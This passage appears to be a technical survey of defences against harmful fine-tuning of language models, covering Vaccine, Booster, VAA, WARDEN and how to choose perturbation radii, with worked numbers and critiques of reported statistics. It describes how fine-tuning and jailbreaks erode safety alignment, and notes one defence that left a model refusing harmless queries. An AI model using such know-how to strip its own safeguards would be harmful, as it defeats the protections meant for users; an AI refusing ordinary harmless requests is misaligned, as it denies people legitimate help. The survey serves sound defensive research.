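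They rescale the noise to the same mean and standard deviation as the representation it disturbs. The added vector is therefore exactly as long as the representation, so the shifts are very large. That may be why random directions do damage here, when small random changes to a model's weights usually don't.

Training reduced the damage considerably in some models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average rate at which noise in the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours produced unsafe answers fell from 57% to 22%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell only from 35% to 28%. The test used held-out cases of the same kind of noise and did not include later fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues also found that gradient-based directions usually did more damage than random ones, but did not train against them.

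Zeroth-order refinement moves the noise from the representations to the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, align a model in the ordinary way and then add a few steps that need no backward pass. Each step draws a random direction $v$, measures the alignment loss $f$ a short distance either way along it, and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{f(w+\beta v)-f(w-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

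where $\beta$ sets the distance. On average, these estimates follow the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each point takes the mean loss of its surroundings. The steps therefore favour weights whose neighbours are also safe.

They tested the refined models under noise and under quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights and activations, refining the most sensitive layers lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 25.0% to 17.7% as measured by one classifier, and from 14.7% to 12.3% by another. Without noise or quantization, the model was no safer than before refinement. Refinement added 13% to the training time. In a control experiment, ten refinement steps after 100 ordinary ones gave better protection than 110 ordinary steps, so the gain didn't come from extra training alone.

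According to the supporting theorem, one sufficiently small refinement step reduces, in expectation, the gap between the average loss at randomly perturbed weights and the loss at the unperturbed weights. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that ordinary alignment has brought its gradient to exactly zero, which a hundred training steps are unlikely to achieve. The average is also a poor measure of rare, damaging directions. If one direction in a thousand raises the loss by 5 and the rest do nothing, the gap is only 0.005. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that depend on the customer's data, and the experiments include no fine-tuning run to test whether refinement helps in those directions.

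## Weighting the alignment examples that fine-tuning erodes first

The methods so far perturb the model in different ways, but none of them identifies which alignment examples fine-tuning damages most. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, found that mostly the same safe answers fail regardless of the customer's task. Their method, VAA, finds these answers in a trial run and trains on them more often, using the mixtures-of-groups set described earlier. The numerical examples below are invented, and derivations without a named source are original.

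### Counting which safe answers fail

To see which examples a model forgets, Chen and colleagues fine-tune an aligned model and repeatedly test it on its own alignment prompts. Let $\text{HS}_i^t$ be 1 if a classifier labels the answer to prompt $i$ harmful at checkpoint $t$, and 0 if not, with $t=0$ before fine-tuning. The forgetting count is

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\big(\text{HS}_i^t>\text{HS}_i^0\big)$$

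where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A prompt that starts safe and gets a harmful answer at three of ten checkpoints has a count of 3. Any count above zero makes the example "forgotten". The definition has an awkward side effect. If the aligned model already answers a prompt harmfully, $\text{HS}_i^0$ is 1, nothing can exceed it, and the prompt counts as unforgotten.

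When fine-tuned on film reviews, the model forgot roughly twice as many examples when 10% or 20% of the data were harmful as when none were. Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between the three sets of forgotten examples by dividing the number of examples found in all three by the size of the smallest set, and they describe this ratio as high. They also found "substantial overlap" across film reviews, news classification and school mathematics, each with 10% harmful data.

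The ratio can overstate agreement because it divides by the size of the smallest set. Suppose the clean run erodes 200 of 2,000 examples, and both harmful runs erode those 200 plus the same 200 others. The ratio is 100%, yet the clean run eroded only half of the examples that the harmful runs did. The ratio should also be compared with what chance would produce. If each run eroded examples at random, the expected ratio would be the product of the two larger shares of examples eroded, here 20% × 20% = 4%. If those shares were both 70%, it would be 49%.

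Chen and colleagues also found that the loss on the forgotten examples rises faster as the weights change. They suspect that ordinary alignment undertrains these examples because they are the minority and the majority's gradients outweigh theirs.

### Two groups from one proxy run

A provider can't run this test on a future customer's data, so VAA uses a proxy. The provider aligns a model in the ordinary way, fine-tunes it on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and computes each alignment example's forgetting count. Examples with a count above zero form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the invulnerable group.

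The threshold is crude because it treats an example that fails once the same as one that fails at every checkpoint, and because classifier errors accumulate over checkpoints. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, then 20 checkpoints would put about 18% of perfectly robust examples in the vulnerable group ($1-0.99^{20}\approx0.18$).

### The objective and the group probabilities

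For each group $g$, VAA mixes the ordinary alignment loss $\ell_g$ with the loss after a damaging change to the weights:

$$f_g(w)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_g(w)+\lambda\,\ell_g(w+\epsilon_g),\qquad \epsilon_g=\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell_g(w)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_g(w)\rVert}$$

Here $\epsilon_g$ is a single gradient step of length $\alpha$, the same approximation that Vaccine uses, but it moves the weights instead of the hidden representations. During training $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model learns the safe answers before it has to defend them. The full problem is

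$$\min_w\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g f_g(w)$$

where the $q_g$ are probabilities that add up to 1.

The optimal solution has an equal objective in every group when the groups compete for the model's capacity, but not in general, contrary to what Chen and colleagues write. For example, if $f_1=w^2+1$ and $f_2=w^2$, the best choice is $w=0$, where the objectives are 1 and 0.

The algorithm adjusts $q$ as training proceeds. Each new $q$ maximizes $\eta\sum_g q_gf_g$ minus the KL divergence from the old one, so it shifts toward the group with the higher loss but pays for moving. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

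$$q_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta f_g}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta f_j}}$$

Suppose both groups start with probability 0.5, the step size $\eta$ is 1, and the objective is 0.9 for the vulnerable group and 0.3 for the other. The numerators are $0.5e^{0.9}\approx1.230$ and $0.5e^{0.3}\approx0.675$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.905, gives new probabilities of 0.646 and 0.354. If the objective values stayed the same, a second update would raise the vulnerable group's probability to 0.769.

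In practice, VAA draws one group according to $q$ at each step and computes only that group's loss. It divides that loss by the group's probability and uses zero for the other group. This gives the right value on average, since $q_g\times f_g/q_g=f_g$. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) includes the same calculation for a related algorithm. The gradient for the model's weights needs no such division, because drawing groups according to $q$ already weights the groups correctly.

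A single update can move the probabilities in the wrong direction. In the example, with $\eta=1$, drawing the vulnerable group gives a scaled loss of $0.9/0.5=1.8$ and raises that group's probability to 0.858. Drawing the other group gives $0.3/0.5=0.6$ and lowers the vulnerable group's probability to 0.354, even though the vulnerable group has the higher loss. With $\eta=0.1$, the two outcomes are 0.545 and 0.485, and their average matches the full update of 0.515. A large step size is risky when a group's probability is low. If the easy group's probability has fallen to 0.05, one draw of it with $\eta=1$ raises it above 0.95.

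### Results on four tasks

Chen and colleagues aligned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 examples and then fine-tuned every weight for five epochs on data that was 10% harmful. They compared VAA with Vaccine, Booster, and with RepNoise, which trains on harmful data during alignment to make such data harder to learn from later. The table gives harmful scores, with fine-tune accuracy in the last column.

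| Method | Film reviews | News | School mathematics | General instructions | Average | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 32.9% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 30.5% | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| RepNoise | 27.9% | 27.3% | 41.8% | 34.7% | 32.9% | 54.3% |
| Vaccine | 27.7% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| Booster | 25.9% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 34.8% | 56.2% |
| VAA | 20.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 27.1% | 24.8% | 56.8% |

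VAA had the lowest harmful score on every task without reducing accuracy, but about a quarter of its answers were still unsafe. The mathematics result also comes from a model that had barely learned the task, with accuracy at 8.6% for VAA and below 7% for every other method.

The gain on general instructions, 3.4 points over ordinary alignment, may be noise. Chen and colleagues report a test set of 1,000 prompts, but nearly all the scores in their main comparisons are multiples of 1/502, which suggests about half that many. The standard error of a difference is then about 3 points, as in the Vaccine experiments. The gains on the other tasks, 10 to 13 points, are much larger than that. Oddly, the smallest gain came on the task most like the proxy data. If VAA worked by predicting what the customer's data would erode, Alpaca should have prepared the model well for another set of general instructions.

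The baselines did worse in these experiments than in some of their original ones. Booster cut the harmful score on film reviews by 7 points here, compared with 25 in its original experiments. The baselines' settings may not have suited the setup here, in which Chen and colleagues trained every weight to simulate the worst case.

After fine-tuning on clean film-review data, VAA's harmful score was 12.4%, against 23.1% for ordinary alignment, so the defence helped even when the fine-tuning was benign. With 20% harmful data, the scores rose to 25.3% and 38.8%. Chen and colleagues also reused the Llama groups to align Qwen2.5-7B without a new proxy run. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the harmful score was 22.1%, against 33.1% for ordinary alignment and 29.5% for Vaccine, the best of the other methods. This result is the best evidence that the groups reflect something about the examples and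 not just about one model.

Their ablations, all on film reviews, help to separate the parts of the method:

| Variant | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| VAA | 20.0% |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Sampling by inverse group frequency | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0% |

Without groups, the score is still 6.5 points below that of ordinary alignment, so the weight perturbation probably accounts for about half of the total gain and the grouping for the other half. Fixed sampling by inverse frequency was worse than no grouping, so showing the model more of the minority group is not enough. The benefit seems to depend on adjusting the sampling probabilities during training. A skeptical reader might most want to see a control with random groups of the same sizes.

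 Such a control would show whether the forgetting count matters or whether any adaptive split would do.

VAA applies the perturbation with a probability that rises from 0 to 100%, so it needs about 1.5 times the backward passes of ordinary alignment, fewer than Vaccine or Booster. That figure excludes the proxy run, in which the model answers all 2,000 alignment prompts at every checkpoint.

### Damage the proxy run didn't predict

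If both groups meet a limit on average loss, every mix of the two meets it too. But the limit applies only to averages over the groups that the proxy run produced. Suppose the invulnerable group has 1,600 examples with a loss of 0.1 each, and fine-tuning on a customer's data raises the loss on 160 of them to 5. The group's average rises to 0.59, even if both groups met a limit of 0.30 when alignment ended. The provider could not have foreseen this with any choice of $q$, because those 160 examples looked as safe as the other 1,440.

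VAA may even leave such examples less protected than ordinary alignment would. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a study of group-robust fine-tuning for structured outputs, points out that worst-case weighting reduces the relative weight of easier groups. Five epochs over 2,000 examples amount to 10,000 draws, or five per example. If half of those draws go to a vulnerable group of 400, each of its examples is drawn 12.5 times on average, while each of the other 1,600 is drawn about three times.

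How often this matters depends on how much the pattern of forgetting varies between tasks. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren arranged the damage in a table with one row per fine-tuning task and one column per earlier training example, and found that a low-rank matrix often approximates it well. If the rank is one, the damage that task $t$ does to example $i$ is $a_tb_i$, where $a_t$ is the task's severity and $b_i$ is the example's fragility. One proxy run would then rank the examples correctly for every task. If the rank is two, the damage is $a_tb_i+c_td_i$, and an example with $b_i=0$ and a large $d_i$ is undamaged in any proxy run with $c_t=0` but badly damaged in a customer's run with a large $c_t$. Low rank is therefore encouraging for VAA but not sufficient, and Jin and Ren studied general training data, not safety examples.

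The similarity between the alignment data and the later fine-tuning data also appears to matter. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues varied this similarity and found that jailbreaks succeeded up to 10.33% more often when it was high. They compared whole alignment datasets, not single examples. Still, if a customer's data resemble alignment examples that are unlike anything in Alpaca, fine-tuning on those data could plausibly do damage that the proxy run missed.

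The weight perturbation offers some protection here. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, an exact search for each group's worst weight change of length at most $\alpha$ would limit both group averages after any fine-tuning run that stayed within that length, whichever examples it eroded. VAA takes one gradient step instead, and Chen and colleagues prove no limit on harm. The step may also be in the wrong direction, because Tang, Peng and colleagues argue in *OASIS* that the perturbations in existing alignment-stage defences often conflict with the gradients of harmful data, and so help the model learn harmful features.

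### Reweighting for new prompts and new preferences

Other researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models in order to guard against different shifts. WARDEN, by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, deals with adversarial prompts. It starts from existing methods that perturb a prompt's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and train the model to refuse anyway. Those methods average the resulting losses $L_i$. WARDEN takes the worst case over a KL ball of radius $\rho$ around the $n$ training examples, which turns the average into

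$$\min_{\beta\ge\kappa}\ (\beta-\kappa)\rho+\beta\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant for numerical stability. In the gradient, each example gets a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/\beta}$. For losses of 1 and 3, the harder example counts 1.1 times as much as the easier one at $\beta=20$, and 55 times as much at $\beta=0.5$. WARDEN either learns $\beta$ along with the model or solves for it at every step, so no proxy run or group label is necessary.

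Zhang and colleagues tested four models with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The gains were largest where the underlying method had left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, one variant lowered the average rate of successful attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%. Another stopped every attack on Llama-3-8B, but the model's score on harmless queries fell to 65%, so it had partly learned to refuse indiscriminately. Each attack used 40 harmful requests, so a single answer changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

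Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address preferences that differ between regions and groups or change over time. They build Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO and analyse how much preference data each needs to learn the best model parameters. In a small example, 70% of the people who supplied the training data prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, but only 40% of later users do. The KL divergence of the later preferences from the earlier ones is

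$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.7}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.3}\approx0.19$$

so a ball of radius 0.2 contains the change.

Neither kind of robustness carries over to later fine-tuning. A robust bound for trained weights $\hat w$ has the form

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\hat w;z)\big]\le\tau$$

and only $Q$ varies in it. If a model's loss is at most 0.5 on each of 100 prompts, no reweighting can push the average above 0.5. A customer's fine-tuning replaces $\hat w$ with other weights, under which ten of those prompts may have a loss of 3, and the bound never considered those weights.

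Reweighted prompts and preferences also don't include the vectors that fine-tuning adds inside the network. WARDEN only perturbs the vectors entering the first layer, and these perturbations generally can't substitute for changes to the layers above.

WARDEN's weighting could still improve VAA. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing their two groups with a continuous vulnerability scale that needs no trial run, and weighting the perturbed losses $\ell_i(w+\epsilon)$ within a KL ball would provide such a scale. An example left intact by fine-tuning on Alpaca would then gain weight whenever the perturbation damaged it. The provider would have to choose the radius of the KL ball as well as the size of the perturbation.

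## Setting the radius: protection against usefulness

A provider has to set the radius ρ before any customer fine-tunes the model. A larger ρ covers more of the shifts that fine-tuning might cause, but it also makes the model worse at other things. Statistical theory gives a formula only for the part of ρ that covers sampling error, so the rest has to be set by experiment. The derivations and worked numbers below are original unless a source is cited.

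### What a larger radius costs in theory

The Lipschitz constant of a loss, written $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$, is its steepest slope, or the most it can change per unit of distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance charges each move its plain length instead of the squared length. If representations move by at most ρ on average, and each unit of movement adds at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ to the loss, then

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$$

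With an average loss of 0.05, a slope of 0.4 and ρ = 2, the limit is 0.05 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.85. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a 95% probability of the safe answer, and a loss of 0.85 to 43%. The same limit holds for the Wasserstein-2 ball and the per-prompt balls of radius ρ, because both lie inside the Wasserstein-1 ball.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the bound is exact if the loss is convex and the data can take any value in the space. Gao (2020) shows in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it is also exact if the loss approaches its steepest slope as the distance moved goes to infinity. An adversary can then leave 99% of the prompts unchanged and move the other 1% by 200 units. The average movement is 2, and the average loss rises by 0.01 × 0.4 × 200 = 0.8.

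Language models generally meet neither condition. Llama models, for example, normalize the last layer's output before turning it into probabilities, which bounds the loss however far the representations move. The slope at infinity is therefore zero, and the loss can't be convex unless it is constant. For such a model, 0.85 is still a valid upper bound, but the true worst case may be lower.

A provider may also care more about the worst prompts than about the average. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of risk, including the average loss over the worst fraction β of cases. For a Wasserstein-$p$ ball, using this average multiplies the slope term by $\beta^{-1/p}$. For the worst 5% of prompts, the factor is 20 when $p=1$ and about 4.5 when $p=2$, so the 0.8 in the example becomes 16 or about 3.6.

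The slope of a large language model is impractical to compute. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs stay within a bounded region, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing such constants is NP-hard. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) built small transformers with a proved limit on the slope. With a limit of 10, a model with 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴. The true slope is surely far smaller, but a certificate can use only the proved limit. Even a slope of 10 in the alignment loss would add 20 to the bound at ρ = 2.

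Robust training can lower the bound by making the loss flatter, but the flatter model can be less safe before any fine-tuning. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.05 and a slope of 0.4, and another has an average loss of 0.30 and a slope of 0.1. The second has the lower bound when ρ is above 5/6. Without fine-tuning, though, its probability of a safe answer is about 74%, compared with 95% for the first.

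Harmless prompts don't appear in the bound, but the model's answers to them may degrade most. Suppose two questions have the same length, one about killing a person and the other about killing a frozen computer process. If their representations at the perturbed layer are 1.5 apart, a ball of radius ρ = 2 around the first contains the second. A model whose loss stays below 0.4 throughout that ball must give the harmless question the refusal meant for the harmful one at least 67% of the time ($e^{-0.4}\approx0.67$). Training can avoid this only by pushing the two representations further apart. The distance between harmful prompts and their harmless neighbours therefore limits how large ρ can usefully be.

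### Sampling error shrinks and future drift does not

In the classical theory, the radius covers the gap between a finite sample and the population it came from. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius that contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$, given $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions:

$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on how quickly the distribution's tails fall off. The formula applies once $N$ is large enough to make the fraction at most 1.

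In high dimensions, the radius shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the dimension. With 10,000 prompts and representations of 4,096 numbers, this factor is $10{,}000^{-1/4096}\approx0.998$, so the prompts reduce the radius by only 0.2%. Halving it would take $2^{4096}$ times as many prompts, a number with more than 1,200 digits. In two dimensions, 10,000 samples would give a factor of about 0.01.

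Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this radius too conservative in practice. The constants are larger than necessary, the formula doesn't account for the particular sample, and the robust loss may exceed the true loss even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. They advise choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which test candidate values on held-out or resampled data.

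Later theory builds on the third of those reasons. A guarantee needs the robust loss to exceed the true loss, but the ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution. Gao proves that, under conditions on the data and the losses, a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough, with a leftover error of order $1/N$ (both up to logarithmic factors). For 10,000 prompts, the rate is 0.01 instead of 0.998. According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), no earlier result in a general setting had combined this faster rate with an exact bound, meaning one with no leftover error.

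All of these results assume that the future data come from the same population as the sample. If fine-tuning then moves that population by a distance $D$, the triangle inequality gives

$$W(\hat P,\text{future})\ \le\ W(\hat P,\text{population})+D$$

Collecting more prompts shrinks only the sampling term. If that term is 0.01 and the drift is 2, nearly all of the radius ρ has to cover the drift, and sampling theory has no formula for the size of the drift.

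Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study a radius meant to cover a real shift. They bound the excess loss in the new environment by a sum in which two terms depend on ρ. The first is the slope multiplied by the distance the ball leaves uncovered, which for Wasserstein-1 is $\max(D-\rho,0)$. The second is a penalty that grows with ρ. If the slope is 0.4, the shift $D$ is 3 and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of radius, these terms add up to 1.2 at ρ = 0, 0.3 at ρ = 3 and 0.6 at ρ = 6. The best radius is the size of the shift, and a larger one only increases the penalty.

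Li and colleagues recommend the same setting when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. They point out that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift. A provider therefore can't derive ρ from the alignment data alone, however many prompts it has.

### What happened when Vaccine's radius grew

Huang and colleagues trained Vaccine, the one-step perturbation method described earlier, with six values of ρ and then fine-tuned each model:

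| ρ | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Alignment loss, first step of fine-tuning | Alignment loss, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 94.4% | 0.0040 | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 95.0% | 0.0041 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% | 0.0051 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% | 0.0059 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% | 0.0077 | 0.0089 |

Up to ρ = 1, the perturbation barely changed the harmful score from its level under ordinary alignment. Raising ρ from 1 to 2 lowered the harmful score by 5.4 points and accuracy by 0.8 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowered the harmful score by another 2.0 points and accuracy by 3.8 points. At ρ = 10, the model misclassified 11.0% of the test examples, nearly twice the 5.6% at ρ = 1.

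With 500 test prompts, chance alone can produce a difference of about three points. The overall fall of 10.2 points is well beyond that, but the changes from ρ = 2 to ρ = 5 and from ρ = 5 to ρ = 10 are not. The sweep therefore gives good evidence that ρ = 10 protects better than ρ = 1, but poor evidence about which value in that range to choose.

The best radius depends on the measure. The alignment loss after fine-tuning is lowest at ρ = 2, the harmful score is lowest at ρ = 10, and accuracy is highest at ρ = 0.1. Between ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the final alignment loss fell by more than four fifths while the harmful score did not change. The increase in loss from fine-tuning also levels off early, at 0.0028 for ρ = 1, 0.0014 for ρ = 2 and 0.0012 for both larger radii. Beyond ρ = 2, a larger radius mostly raised the loss before fine-tuning. The harmful score still kept falling, perhaps because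 those models were already safer on unseen prompts before fine-tuning, but the sweep has no harmful scores from that stage to test this.

Accuracy on other tasks was similar with and without Vaccine: 89.2% for both on news classification, 22.4% against 23.4% on school mathematics, and 44.2% against 43.1% on general instructions. On film reviews, Vaccine's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 95.0% as the harmful share of the data went from zero to 20%. Huang and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may undo the perturbation's small damage to task performance, at the cost of alignment. If so, the customer's model regains full accuracy when most of the protection is gone.

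Results at the other noise levels confirm that random noise gives a much worse trade-off between harmful score and accuracy than gradient perturbation. With noise of variance 0.01, the harmful score was 53.6% and accuracy was 69.6%, whereas gradient perturbation with ρ = 1 gave a similar harmful score, 54.4%, at 94.4% accuracy. Noise of variance 0.1 lowered the harmful score to 37.2%, below any gradient setting, but accuracy fell to 56.4%, close to guessing.

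The two scales are not comparable, since one is a variance and the other a length. If the noise enters every coordinate of all 32 layers, as the gradient perturbation does, a single token has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 noisy numbers. At variance 0.005, the noise vector for that token has a length of about $\sqrt{0.005\times131{,}072}\approx26$, while the gradient perturbation has a total length of 2 for an entire batch. But the noise typically moves only $\sqrt{0.005}\approx0.07$ along the most harmful direction. Moving 2 units in that direction would take a variance of about 4, but the model had already stopped working at 1. Most of the noise that the model can tolerate therefore falls in directions that hardly affect safety.

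### Less harmful content or more refusals

VaccineBooster, a method from a November 2026 workshop paper, combines Vaccine's perturbation with Booster's simulated harmful step. Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, with Booster, and with both, then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples. Before this fine-tuning, every version refused all ten test prompts. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's content filter and is lower for safer content.

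| Method | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation perturbation only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Weight-based method only | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 20% | 0.315 |
| Both, repeated run | 40% | 0.329 |

Akram and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which representation perturbation makes the answers less harmful and the weight-based method preserves refusals. The evidence that representation perturbation reduces harm comes mainly from varying ρ in the combined method. As ρ rose from 0.5 to 4, the moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, and the number of flagged answers fell from five to three out of ten. But representation perturbation alone had the worst moderation score of the three methods, so any benefit may depend on combining it with the weight-based method.

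The evidence for the other half is even weaker. The refusal rates of 50% and 20% represent five and two refusals out of ten. Chance could easily produce that gap ($p=0.35$), and most of it disappeared in the repeated run. Making the weight-based term a thousand times stronger left the refusal rate between 30% and 40%. Separating 50% from 20% would take about forty prompts per method, by the paper's own estimate.

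They apply ρ to each layer separately, so their range of 0.5 to 4 corresponds to combined lengths of 2.8 to 22.6 over 32 layers. The largest combined length is more than twice the largest in the 2024 sweep. Its effect on usefulness is unknown, because the attack data contained no ordinary task on which to measure accuracy.

A model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests or forgetting what it knew, and fine-tune accuracy on film reviews measures neither. Among the defences discussed earlier, one variant of WARDEN made a model refuse too many harmless queries, and TAR made a model lose much of its general knowledge. These side effects are a reason to test Vaccine for both problems, but they can't be used to estimate its results because Vaccine perturbs different things.

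### Ways to be less conservative

The easiest way to lose less usefulness is to exclude some shifts from the ball. Targeted Vaccine perturbs only some layers, and a provider could similarly restrict the perturbation to a few directions, giving up protection against shifts elsewhere. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) keeps all directions but replaces the single global budget with one for each region of the data. Under a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius 1, an adversary can leave 95% of the prompts alone and move the other 5% by 20 units each. With regional budgets, a provider could limit the average movement to 1 within that 5% as well. Papagoudis and Boskos don't prove a finite-sample guarantee for such sets. Regional budgets would also be a mistake if fine-tuning concentrates its damage on a few prompts, such as those most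 like the customer's data.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, keep the full ball and give it less influence. They note that worst-case distributions often sit on a handful of points even when the real distribution is continuous, so training prepares for scenarios that rarely occur. Their objective mixes the two kinds of loss:

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\theta\,\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]$$

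Where the Lipschitz bound is exact, the mixed objective equals $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\theta\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$, so an equal mix ($\theta = 1/2$) at ρ = 2 is equivalent to ordinary robust training at ρ = 1. The two differ only for curved losses. The mixed objective is also a worst case, but over distributions that leave a share $1-\theta$ of the prompts unchanged, whereas fine-tuning moves nearly all of them.

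Another option does away with the fixed radius. The penalty method described earlier charges for distance instead of capping it, and the provider then has to choose the price. In robust satisficing, which Li and colleagues compare with distributionally robust optimization, the provider chooses an acceptable loss $b$ in the absence of any shift. Training then looks for the smallest $k$ that satisfies

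$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ b+k\,W(Q,\hat P)\qquad\text{for every } Q$$

If the losses of the two models from earlier rise linearly, only the first qualifies at $b=0.15$, with $k=0.4$. If the provider can tolerate $b=0.30$, the second qualifies with $k=0.1$. This rate of deterioration applies to shifts of every size, but it gives a limit on harm only when the size of the shift is known. Li and colleagues find that a fixed radius works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't. Satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is greatly underestimated.

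Probabilistic robustness replaces the worst-case loss with a quantile, such as the level that the loss does not exceed for 99% of random perturbations. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) place it between average-loss training and adversarial training, and credit it to Robey and colleagues (2022).

In high dimensions, protecting against 99% of random perturbations can leave a model exposed to the worst one. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.4 in a single direction out of 4,096, and ρ = 2. The worst perturbation adds 0.8 to the loss. A random one, as calculated earlier, typically moves only about 0.03 along that direction, and the 99th percentile is 0.07, which adds 0.03 to the loss. A model could easily pass this test and still have no protection against the worst perturbation. The work on loss landscapes discussed earlier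 found that harmful fine-tuning is close to the worst case for safety and far from random. The quantile would be more informative if the perturbations came from trial fine-tuning runs instead of being drawn at random.

Trial runs also let the provider move the centre of the ball. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, proves that the guarantee holds even if the ball isn't centred on the original data, as long as the ball contains the true distribution with the stated probability. Suppose every trial run shifts the representations by 3 in a common direction, with individual deviations of up to 1. A ball centred on the original representations needs a radius of 4, while one centred on the common shift needs a radius of only 1. The smaller ball excludes the original representations, so the provider would have to train on those too. In Guo's experiments,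 learned sets could improve reliability but did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions.

### Choosing ρ from trial runs

Since theory can't supply the size of the drift, the provider has to measure it. One procedure uses split-conformal calibration, a statistical method that Guo applies to Wasserstein radii:

1. List the kinds of fine-tuning that ρ should cover, including the datasets, the share of harmful examples, the optimizer and the length of the run.
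2. Align a model at a starting radius such as 2, and carry out $K$ trial runs drawn at random from that list.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the vectors that fine-tuning has added for a set of harmful prompts kept out of alignment. Record the highest root-mean-square length that each run reaches, or the longest single vector if the guarantee is to hold for every prompt.
4. Sort the $K$ values from smallest to largest and take number $\lceil(K+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$. A new run of the same kind stays within this value with probability at least $1-\beta$.
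5. Align again at that radius and measure with fresh trial runs, because the new model will drift by a different amount. Repeat until the measured value fits inside the radius used in training.
6. Test the final model's harmful score, fine-tune accuracy, general knowledge and answers to harmless requests. If the cost is too high, lower ρ and state the smaller share of runs that it covers.

For 90% coverage with 19 runs, the provider uses the 18th-smallest value, say 3.1, as the target radius. 90% coverage requires at least nine runs, and with only nine the provider must use the largest value. 99% coverage requires at least 99 runs.

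The measured drift sometimes has to be rescaled before it is used as ρ in the training code. Vaccine spreads ρ across the whole batch, so with five prompts per batch and ρ = 3.1, the root-mean-square perturbation per prompt is 1.4. Matching a measured drift of 3.1 would take ρ = 3.1 × √5 ≈ 6.9, which is in the range of the 2024 sweep where accuracy had begun to fall faster than the harmful score.

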